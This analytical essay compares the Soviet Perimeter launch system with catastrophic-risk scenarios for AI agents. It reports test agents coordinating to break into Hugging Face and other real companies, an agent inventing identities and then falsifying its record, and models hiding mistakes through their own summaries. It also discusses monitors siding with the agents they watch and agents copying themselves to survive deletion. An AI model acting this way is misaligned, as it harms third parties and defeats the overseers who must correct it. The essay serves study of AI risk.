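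Most later writers accept the version with a crew, but their accounts are not independent, because Hoffman and the *Wired* article both drew on Yarynich. Blair had moved toward this version by 2007, when he called the system semi-automatic. His 1993 article already described people in the bunker, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". An officer who turns a key when a light comes on is much less of a check on a launch than one who must decide whether the country has been attacked.

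Russian officers have said the system still works. Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, warned that it might become ineffective after the United States withdrew from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. On 31 July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Neither man said whether the system was switched on or how much its crew can decide.

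### How a false launch could happen

In Barrett's fault tree, a mistaken Perimeter launch requires four conditions to hold together: a working Perimeter exists, Russian leaders have activated it in what they perceive as a crisis, it detects false signs of an American nuclear attack, and its operator lets the launch proceed. The false signs are an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of communication with the leadership at about the same time. A meteorite or a terrorist's nuclear bomb could cause the first of these signs.

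Written as a formula, the yearly rate of such launches is

e × c × s × m × l × o

Here e is the chance that a working system exists, c is the fraction of time the leaders perceive a crisis, and s is the fraction of crisis time the system is on. The letter m is the number of events per year near Moscow that the sensors would register as a nuclear explosion, l is the chance that the links fail at about the same time, and o is the chance that the crew launches.

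A meteorite is unlikely to trigger a launch, although no one can prevent one from exploding near Moscow. Barrett reports that about eight asteroids a year explode on Earth with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres around Moscow covers about 0.006% of the planet's surface, so such an explosion should happen there roughly once in 2,000 years. If the leaders perceive a crisis 0.1% of the time, which is about the share implied by the 2013 model's most likely crisis rate, an explosion would coincide with a crisis once in two million years. Even then, a launch would occur only if the links failed and the crew carried it out.

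An asteroid explosion can resemble a nuclear detonation. In October 1990 an asteroid exploded over the central Pacific, and American satellites registered it as a possible nuclear event. The Department of Defense took several months to establish what it was, while a Perimeter crew might have an hour to do so.

A bomb in Moscow is much more dangerous than a meteorite because it can satisfy two conditions at once, which reliability engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Multiplying m by l protects against false alarms only if the links usually work when an explosion happens. Suppose, as an invented example, that the links are down one hour in a thousand for unrelated reasons. For a meteorite that leaves the city intact, l is 0.001. If a nuclear blast in the capital has an even chance of cutting the links, l is 0.5, and the second check stops half of the false alarms instead of nearly all.

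Barrett describes a scenario in which Russian leaders activate Perimeter during a standoff with NATO. Two days later, terrorists detonate a nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes later, another in the Moscow region. The second blast sets off the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The official in the bunker has felt the explosion and sees on his console that every condition for a launch has been met. He doesn't know about the explosion near Washington, which might have led him to conclude that this was not an American attack. A strike by a third country such as China could be even worse, because it would probably hit explosive targets and communications almost simultaneously, as Perimeter's designers expected an American strike to do.

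The 0.1% may also overstate how much protection the crisis condition gives. Katayev said his department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. If leaders had a working Perimeter and left it on throughout such a period, c × s would have been close to 1 for years. A crisis also makes the other conditions more likely to be met. Communication channels carry more traffic and may come under cyberattack, and officers who know the enemy has weapons that disable electronics are quicker to interpret an outage as the start of a war.

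The remaining check is the crew, who could doubt the alarm as Petrov did in 1983. But the system gives them authority only when they have lost contact with anyone who could confirm or correct what the console shows. If they refused to launch, they would have to do so with little evidence beyond what the machine had already used.

According to Blair, they might also be the last people able to refuse. The command rockets send their orders directly to the missiles, without any action by the officers at the silos. Perimeter's design therefore gives those officers no chance to use the kind of judgement that Soviet command centres used when they ignored the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s.

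### The argument that Perimeter made war less likely

Some analysts think that Perimeter reduced the danger. A leader who believes that incoming missiles will kill him has to launch before they land or risk never launching at all. Perimeter lets him switch it on and wait instead. If the alarm is false, there is no explosion, the links hold, and the system shuts down, but if it is real, someone else will retaliate. Yarynich described the system as a buffer against such hasty decisions, and Barrett reports a similar argument from Blair's later work, with the proviso that the system has this effect only if the leaders trust it.

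The logic is sound, and we can estimate how reliable Perimeter would have to be. Suppose leaders would launch in response to 2% of the false alarms that reach them, as in the earlier invented example, and that having Perimeter lowers this to 1%. It then prevents one mistaken launch per hundred false alarms. If leaders switch it on at every false alarm, it reduces the total risk as long as fewer than one activation in a hundred ends in a mistaken launch by Perimeter. An hour-long activation would easily meet that standard, because a mistaken launch would require an actual explosion within that hour. An activation lasting weeks, in a crisis involving several nuclear powers, is harder to judge.

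It is much less certain that Perimeter had this effect on Soviet leaders. In the interview where he described the Dead Hand, Korobushin said the main objective for his control systems was to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and that he believed they had met it. A decision took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. Surikov claimed the basic Soviet position was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed officials did not trust their systems to survive an attack and respond. Danilevich reversed Yarynich's reasoning, arguing that better warning and faster missiles gave leaders enough time to confer, so they no longer needed an automatic system.

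If these officials are right, Perimeter supplemented launch on warning and did little to replace it. Russia's current doctrine, which allows launch on warning, supports this view. No leader is known to have switched on Perimeter and waited when he would otherwise have launched. Such a system could even encourage leaders to take more risks in a crisis, if they believed that nobody could gain from killing them.

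### Why keep it secret?

*Deterrence by punishment* means preventing an act by threatening to harm whoever commits it. It can't work if the enemy doesn't know about the threat. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, and the title character points out that the machine has no purpose if it is kept secret. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s.

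Barrett answers that the most important audience was Russian. If Soviet generals were confident that retaliation would follow in any case, they had less reason to press for a first strike or for launch on warning. The Russian space writer Alexander Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". Secrecy does not undermine a system meant to reassure its own side, and it makes the system harder for an enemy to attack.

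Soviet leaders announced that they would answer even a single American nuclear weapon with full force, but Danilevich said they would in fact have met to discuss what to do. Yet they kept Perimeter secret, even though revealing it would have made retaliation more believable. Now that Perimeter is public, Russian politicians can use it as a threat, as Medvedev did.

### Other answers to the same problem

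The idea of a machine that retaliates automatically is older than Perimeter. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a doomsday machine, a device that would destroy all human life if its computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn used it to test theories of deterrence, because it would be close to ideal if a good deterrent only had to be frightening, certain and cheap. He rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people. Perimeter could do less damage and its owners could switch it off, but it shares the principle of promising retaliation before anyone knows what the situation will be.

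The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put radio transmitters on Minuteman missiles to broadcast orders to American forces after an attack. When Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had merely copied this, Hines objected that in the American system someone had to push a button to launch the rocket, and Danilevich agreed. The United States relied on pre-delegation for the decision to retaliate. According to Blair, commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's sensors check for almost the same conditions, but American planners left officers to judge whether the conditions were met.

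In Britain, each prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister may order them to retaliate, to hold back or to use their own judgement. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so their contents remain secret. A submarine crew at sea is under less pressure than officers in a bunker near Moscow, because the submarine is difficult to find and destroy and the crew can spend time checking whether Britain has been destroyed.

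In 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own dead hand. They argued in *War on the Rocks*, a website on military affairs, that stealthy and hypersonic missiles were shortening the time to detect an attack, decide and respond. They suggested an AI system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea. He favoured using AI almost everywhere in the military except in nuclear command and control.

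Their proposal is riskier than Perimeter because a system meant to respond before an incoming attack lands has to act on warnings, whereas Perimeter responds to explosions. Real explosions near Moscow are extremely rare, but NORAD's false alarms were routine, and an automated system would have to dismiss every false alarm. Since no country has ever suffered a large nuclear attack, its designers would also have no real examples of one to train or test it on.

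### Promises to keep people in the decision

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time American and Chinese leaders had jointly done so. A month later Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

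In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. Russia, the only country known to have built a system like Perimeter, had made no public pledge comparable to those of the other four powers.

The pledges are political statements that no inspector can check, and they leave open what counts as a human decision. If a leader activates Perimeter and a crew of three then decides to launch, people have clearly kept control. If sensors trigger the launch, a government could still claim that a human decided, because the leader accepted the consequences when he switched the system on. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to launch. It allows AI to interpret satellite data and advise the president, so a human may still make the decision but base it on a confident false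 warning.

### A machine that judges a condition

In every version of the testimony, people set Perimeter's purpose and had to switch it on, and the machine checked only whether their conditions were met. Its possible errors were therefore misclassifications, such as mistaking a terrorist's bomb for an American attack or a cut cable for the destruction of the government.

Some of these mistakes could occur in any automated system, including an AI agent. Two checks that seem independent can fail together if one event affects both. A human supervisor adds little protection if he sees only the evidence the machine gives him. Letting a system treat its operators' silence as permission to act is also dangerous. Perimeter's designers did this, and so does a company that lets an AI agent carry on when its operators stop answering, even if the agent's task is harmless.

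However, analysts can draw a fault tree for Perimeter because its designers fixed the route to a launch in advance. The system cannot cut its own links to the General Staff to make a launch more likely, and it has no other way to reach the missiles if someone switches it off. Its owners also know what they wanted it to do, so they can say what would count as a mistake. An AI agent with a misaligned goal could classify every event correctly and still cause a disaster, possibly by a route that nobody had put in the tree.

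We can't tell from Perimeter's safety record how likely that is. The system has gone about forty years without a mistaken launch, but it has apparently been switched off for most of that time, and it has never had to choose how to carry out its task.

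## How an AI system could cause catastrophe without anyone deciding to

Nobody can draw an AI agent's route to a disaster in as much detail as Perimeter's, so people who worry about misaligned goals usually describe a rough outline instead:

1. Training leaves a system with a goal its developers did not intend.
2. The system gathers resources and keeps itself running, because both help with the goal.
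3. Its owners deploy it where it can reach money, networks, laboratories or weapons.
4. It acts on the goal, and its actions do great harm.
5. People notice too late, or they notice and can't stop it.

Philosophers call the argument for step 2 *instrumental convergence*. A program that proves theorems and a program that maximises a company's sales have different aims, but both would do better with more computers, and neither would achieve anything after someone deleted it. The argument doesn't assume that the system is hostile or craves power. It is weaker for small goals, because an agent that can finish its task in ten minutes would gain little from more computers.

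Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, call a powerful AI outside human control a novel class of threat actor. Writing from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, they point out that traditional defence planning deals with human adversaries, whether states or smaller groups. They based this warning on experiments and AI companies' published policies, but a year later there were real incidents to examine.

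### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

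OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and return a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. But the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the specified way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

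Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages for the others in a shared service for installing software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Over the next three days about 700 agents joined an attack that reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

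The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the academic paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag on the first day and passed.

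METR used an AI system to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in credentials or infrastructure more generally. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions. Under either explanation, the agents were after a test score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent either.

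*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the year's incidents by two criminologists at Georgetown University, uses verbs such as "hoped" and "believed" only to describe the content of an agent's written reasoning. That reasoning can be misleading about what caused the behaviour, so the agents' actions are much better established than their motives.

### Anthropic's breaches and the British test runs

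Incidents like the July intrusion have happened at more than one company. Lemieux and Abouzeid summarise four that Anthropic disclosed, in which its Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a single copy of Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 computers installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those computers to get into a real security company's database. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

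Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but treated the fact that it could reach the company as permission to attack. A third, an internal research model, stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 hacking tests from 25 to 28 July with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of these runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer who maintained public software to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code.

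His refusal prevented harm, as an officer's refusal might in a nuclear launch, but he was a stranger the agent had chosen to approach and had no place in a chain of command. No procedure required the agent to get his consent, and another agent might have chosen someone less careful.

### Which agents refused?

Many of the agents in the July attack wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. METR describes only one agent that clearly stayed out, after concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote a similar passage from OpenAI's records in which an agent, possibly a different one, calls the attack clearly unethical and declines to join.

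Other agents took part in the attack but refused some actions. One could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A peer vetoed the email, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. METR thinks the peer had probably joined the attack itself.

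About 500 agents used the board without attacking Hugging Face, but they shouldn't all be counted as refusals, because some may have finished before the attack started or had other work. A better group to look at is the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined, and nobody has established why each of the others, about 50 at most, stayed out.

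No agent alerted a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, others that they had no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. An officer who doubts an alarm has a duty to tell a superior and a way to reach one. OpenAI could give its agents a similar duty and a channel for reporting, so this weakness is easier to fix than a bad goal, though the channel would help only if the agents used it.

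### Why copies are poor guards

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for any plan to have AI agents check each other, as officers do under the two-person rule.

Suppose three officers must all consent before something dangerous can happen, and each consents half the time, independently of the others. All three will consent in one case out of eight. If the officers are replaced by three copies of a model that always give the same answer, all three will consent in half of all cases, so the second and third copies add no protection. If the copies are certain to give the same answer in only half of all cases and answer independently in the rest, all three will consent about 31% of the time, still two and a half times as often as the officers.

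Whatever they really prevented, Arkhipov could disagree with his colleagues and Petrov could doubt his equipment. People differ in training, temperament and how they feel on the day, whereas copies of a model have the same learned weights and differ only in their instructions, what they have read so far and some randomness in how they produce text.

The timing is better evidence that the copies moved together than the 90% participation rate, which 533 unrelated people would also produce if each had a 90% chance of joining. Participation was around 20% until one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, then passed 90% within hours. Shared training may explain the jump, but so may the encouragement the agents were reading in each other's messages. People also follow a crowd, so some of this effect would remain with human guards.

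Copies of an AI system can also share a refusal. In an Anthropic experiment that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, an agent declined to invent new ways for AI systems to misbehave and recorded its discomfort in a shared notebook. Later agents that used the notebook also declined. The usual measurements looked normal, and the researchers took three days to notice the refusals.

Independence between agents reduces the risk when everyone must consent, but increases it when one agent can do the damage alone. If 700 independent agents each had a 1% chance of trying something disastrous, at least one would almost certainly try, whereas the chance would stay at 1% if all 700 always acted alike. The July attack was closer to the case where one agent can do the damage alone, since it could start without a unanimous vote and a single refusal could not end it.

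METR's own investigation faced the problem of using one copy of a model to monitor another. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not state explicitly that an agent's behaviour was malicious. They saw no sign that it lied, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

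### How far this was from catastrophe

Nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents, and the damage was to computer systems and private data. They provide good evidence for some steps in the five-step outline and almost none for others.

| Step | What happened in 2026 | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces a misaligned goal | Models learned to cheat and to probe the systems around them | A harmful goal that lasts across tasks and over months |
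| The goal makes resources and survival useful | Agents collected access and credentials for general use | Agents outside experiments fighting to stay in operation |
| Deployment gives reach | Agents in closed tests reached the internet and other companies | Reach into systems whose failure would kill many people |
| The system acts | Agents broke into real companies | Action that causes mass harm |
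| People notice late or can't stop it | OpenAI noticed six days after the intrusion ended | People trying to stop an agent and failing |

OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model and found that agents searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools more often as the run went on. The training then reinforced this behaviour, though nobody at OpenAI had asked for it. Training reinforces whatever earns a higher score, and agents that cheated successfully scored higher.

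The July agents did gather resources, as instrumental convergence predicts. Some wrote that they had drifted from their tasks and were now pursuing whatever might help the group. But they did not protect themselves. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, and one coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". This is not as reassuring as it may seem, because instrumental convergence predicts that a system will protect its goal, and an agent whose peers share the goal can give up its own run and still advance it. In simulated office settings, researchers have found that models sometimes resort to blackmail when they face replacement, but no real incident of 2026 has depended on self-preservation.

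The July incident fell furthest short of catastrophe at the last step, because people could still stop the agents. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, agents that had been using it noted that their credentials no longer worked, and some waited. They were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could also end them by stopping the test. An agent that had copied itself elsewhere would be much harder to stop, but none is known to have done this in July.

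After 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, but according to its timeline the agents went on to gain administrator access to a research cluster before it began stopping the test runs. METR agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so its report doesn't establish how much worse they might have behaved. The incident fell short of catastrophe partly because of what the agents were trying to do and partly because of what they happened to be able to reach.

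### Decisions to use a product

People made many decisions before the July intrusion. They trained a model to persist with difficult tasks and gave its agents a shared software service. To measure what the model could do, they ran the test without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the later security alerts did not grasp the importance of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

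These were all decisions to build, test or keep using a product, not to attack Hugging Face. Probably everyone involved would have refused if somebody had proposed an attack. Leaders in an inadvertent nuclear war are wrong about the facts but know they are ordering a launch, whereas the staff on call on 27 June were deciding whether to interrupt a test.

Nuclear risk models assume that leaders' reluctance to kill a great many people is a safeguard. That safeguard is missing when no one decides to cause the catastrophe. An engineer deciding whether to restart a test isn't knowingly choosing whether to kill people, so he has no such reason to hesitate. The same would be true of a manager who connects an agent to a power company's network to save money, and of another who expands the project a year later because it went well.

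A defender of the technology can reply that the many human decisions involved make the risk governable. A government or a company can attach rules to each decision, and the decisions come early, when changing course is easier. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue along these lines, attributing the incidents to failed controls around the agents rather than to something inherent in the agents. They cite developers' own tests, in which running models with the setup used for released products cut the bad behaviour a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

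This reply is strong but incomplete. A president facing an alarm has minutes and no good options, while OpenAI had seven weeks between the first message on the board in May and the outage in July. But governing a series of small decisions requires someone to see where they lead, and in this case the people who had the information were not the people who had the authority.

### What the pauses showed

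OpenAI's pauses in 2026 support both sides. After the intrusion, it locked away the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs without needing a treaty or a rival's consent. No nuclear power has responded to an exercise that went badly by taking its weapons out of service for a few weeks.

An earlier pause went worse. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, closed the weakness it had found and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents had a new board running. OpenAI notes that these agents came from a model trained while the earlier board existed, so they may have learned in training to make one.

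A pause helps only if people use it to find out what went wrong. In July, the company fixed a security hole without realising that it also had a problem with the model. The longer delay came after the damage, so it would have been no remedy if the damage had been irreversible, however responsibly the company carried it out.

The company also decides when a voluntary pause ends. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its largest planned training run was on hold until 28 August, two days after OpenAI published its account of the intrusion. The pause may have been long enough, but outsiders had little way to judge. OpenAI has since said it doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A company that believes this and keeps going faces a problem familiar to nuclear strategists, because stopping alone may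 only let a rival get ahead.

### Were these just configuration errors?

The simplest objection to treating these events as evidence about misaligned goals is that people set up the tests badly, and there is plenty of evidence that they did. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a shared service with security flaws. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet connection when they did have one. Some of the British tests had faulty prompts. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

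However, the setup does not fully explain the behaviour, because different models behaved very differently in similar conditions. In the British tests, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35, about one-seventh the rate. When Anthropic recreated its incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. The British institute also found that its faulty prompts were not the full explanation, because some agents acted the same way with correct prompts.

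Anthropic later revised its view and judged that its models' reasoning had been biased toward concluding that they were in a simulation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. The configuration errors gave the agents an opportunity, and how they used it depended on their training. Companies will go on making configuration errors, so a safe model has to behave safely even when they occur.

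### Do current systems have lasting goals?

A better objection is that the July agents had nothing like the stable, long-term goal that the catastrophe scenario requires. People had given them their task, and they went wrong mainly in how they pursued it. Each agent's work ended with its run, and none is known to have carried a plan of its own into an unrelated job.

Even so, the project outlived the agents that started it. The agent that founded the main message board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, and that second agent went on to organise hundreds of others. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently question the goals they adopted from each other. In one case, an agent paused because it judged an action unauthorised, and another replied "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

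Agents have also left instructions for themselves. On long tasks, a model may summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies wrote instructions into these summaries to conceal mistakes, and later stages often followed them. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a monitor caught this six weeks later.

A goal kept in notes and summaries is fragile because someone can delete them. A goal that training had fixed in the weights would survive the deletion and appear in every copy. The return of the message board in July suggests that a habit can survive this way, but a habit of looking for help falls far short of an ambition. The largest unknown in this outline is whether training will produce lasting goals as companies build agents for longer and longer tasks.

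### Harm with no agent behind it

Some researchers think it is a mistake to focus on a single agent with a bad goal, because many systems could cause a disaster together even if none of them aims at anything harmful. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite economic experiments in which pricing programs responded to each other's prices and ended up charging more than a competitive market would allow, without any agreement between them.

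Suppose a thousand hospitals use AI agents to order medicines, and a drug factory closes. Every agent sees the news and orders three months' supply instead of one. Each order is sensible and would pass any check by its hospital. Together, the orders empty the warehouses in a day, and the hospitals that ordered last get nothing. Nobody could find a misaligned goal in any of the agents, and switching one off would change almost nothing. If the agents are copies of one model, they are more likely to react in the same way at the same time.

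This objection makes the problem larger, because such a catastrophe could happen without the first two steps of the outline. Training each system to pursue exactly the goal its owner intended would not prevent it. Relying on systems to refuse harmful orders would not prevent it either, because no single order in the example warrants refusal.

The July episode includes a small example of this. No person or AI agent seems to have intended the outage on 4 July. The agents needed the service and crashed it because so many of them were using it at once.

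## Can an AI agent be deterred?

No threat could have prevented the outage of 4 July, because no agent was trying to cause it. Threats work only on something that can choose between actions and considers their consequences. Nuclear states fit that description well enough that their governments have relied on deterrence for national survival for more than seventy years. An AI agent might fit it too, since planning means comparing the consequences of different actions. But a threat has to matter enough in that comparison to change which action the agent chooses, and it can fail to do so in several ways.

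### When a threat works

In its simplest form, deterrence is a sum. An actor holds back when

(p × G) − (q × L) < V

Here p is the chance that the act succeeds, G is the gain if it does, q is the chance of punishment, L is the loss from punishment, and V is the value of holding back.

Suppose a government is considering seizing a neighbour's province. In this invented example, it has a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 20 because the neighbour's ally retaliates. Attacking is therefore worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8. If nothing changes for the government when it holds back, the value of holding back, V, is 0, and it does not attack. But if it believes that the ally will attack it anyway unless it moves first, and that it would lose 15 in that attack, V falls to −15. Attacking is then the better choice, even though the threat of retaliation is as strong as before.

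The ally has failed to provide *assurance*, the credible promise that an actor who holds back will not be punished anyway. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) traces this requirement to the economist Thomas Schelling, who defined deterrence as a combination of threats and assurances. The ally could make a harsher threat instead, but it would have to raise the loss from 20 to about 28 to restrain a government that expects −15. No harsher threat is available against someone who expects to lose everything.

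*Deterrence by denial* means preventing an act by making it unlikely to succeed. If the neighbour fortifies its border and cuts the chance of success from 10% to 1%, the attack is worth −17, and even the frightened government does not attack.

### From states to software

A threat of punishment can work only if the deterrer can identify whoever acted. The actor has to perceive the threat, believe it, and value something the punishment can reach. It also has to be better off holding back. Nuclear states usually meet these conditions, though the false alarms and misread exercises of the Cold War show how badly they can misperceive threats.

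Generous and colleagues point out that a nuclear attacker could not expect to stay anonymous, because satellites detect launches and forensic scientists can trace nuclear material. They worry that AI will help people build weapons that are harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or biological agents that take a long time to cause symptoms. AI agents can be hard to trace as well. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI, which had the agents' records on its own computers, made the connection four days later. Investigators would have a much harder time with an agent running on stolen machines. Threatening to punish every AI system for an attack by an unknown one would leave the others with no assurance that they could avoid punishment by not attacking.

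An agent can perceive a threat more easily, because developers can write one into its instructions or training data. The training data already contains much of the relevant information. Generous and colleagues complain that companies train AI on public accounts of how people detect and counter malicious behaviour, and they compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. A deterrer has to publish the threat but would rather keep the detection methods secret, and the training data of a system trained on most of the internet may include both.

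It is much harder to find something the agent values, in the sense of something its behaviour tends to protect. Soviet leaders' fear of a decapitation strike showed that they valued their own survival, which American planners could threaten. The developers of a misaligned AI may not know what its goal is. Even shutdown, the most obvious threat, may not deter an agent, since some of the July agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs. A threat to the goal itself would apply to any goal-directed system, but the deterrer would have to know the goal to make one.

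States make threats believable by putting something of their own at risk, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would kill them. AI developers have made their own threats harder to believe by routinely testing models in invented situations. A model that has learned this may treat a real threat as part of another test, much as Claude Mythos 5 described a real target as simulated. Deleting a model would also be expensive for the developer, since it destroys something the company has spent heavily to build and hopes to sell. OpenAI locked away its research model after July, which is some evidence that a company will accept this loss.

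The last condition may be the worst problem. A nuclear state that keeps the peace goes on existing much as before, but companies replace their models with newer ones however well the old ones behave. A company that discovered a misaligned goal would also try to train it out, even if the system had never acted on it. A system with such a goal is therefore in the same position as the frightened government, which expects −15 if it does nothing. Changing that would require people to bargain with the system and keep their word.

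### What can people take from a system with copies?

A developer can shut down, delete or retrain an AI agent, but none of these penalties is quite like punishing a person. Shutdown ends a run but leaves the weights on a disk, so the operator can start the system again the next day. Shutdown therefore defeats the agent's goal if that goal is to finish one task, but only interrupts its pursuit if the goal is in the weights and outlasts the task.

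People can delete only the copies of an agent that they can find. Suppose an agent has copied itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control, and investigators have a 90% chance of finding and deleting any one copy. A single copy survives 10% of the time. If the searches are independent, at least one of ten copies survives about 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty survives 99.5% of the time. These figures overstate the chance of survival if the copies leave similar traces, because investigators who have found one will know what to look for. Still, an agent can weaken the threat of deletion by making more copies of itself, and a state has no similar way to protect its capital from a nuclear strike.

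For a system that acts to advance a goal, retraining is at least as bad as deletion, though it seems the mildest penalty because the model survives. Retraining changes what the model does, and may even make it work against its old goal. The threat of retraining could therefore deter such a system, but it gives the system as much reason to hide its goal as to give up harmful acts.

Courts also punish people partly to deter others. Other copies of an AI agent learn that one was deleted only if someone tells them or trains them on it. A developer who can train them can also try to change their behaviour directly, so the threat of deletion adds little.

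### What states learned from terrorists

Terrorist groups are a useful intermediate case between states and AI agents because they consist of people but lack much of what makes a state easy to threaten. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* recounts that a 2002 RAND report called deterrence "too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) summarise the usual argument that terrorists cannot be deterred because they are irrational, value their political ends far above anything a state could threaten, and are impossible to find. Most people who doubt that an AI agent can be deterred make similar points.

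Trager and Zagorcheva reject that conclusion. They set two conditions for deterrence, quoted by Darnell in *Deterrence in Counter Terrorism*: the threatened party must understand the threat, and calculations of cost and benefit must sufficiently influence its decisions. These conditions are easy to meet, and even a man who is willing to die in an attack may meet them, since he may still care whether the attack achieves anything.

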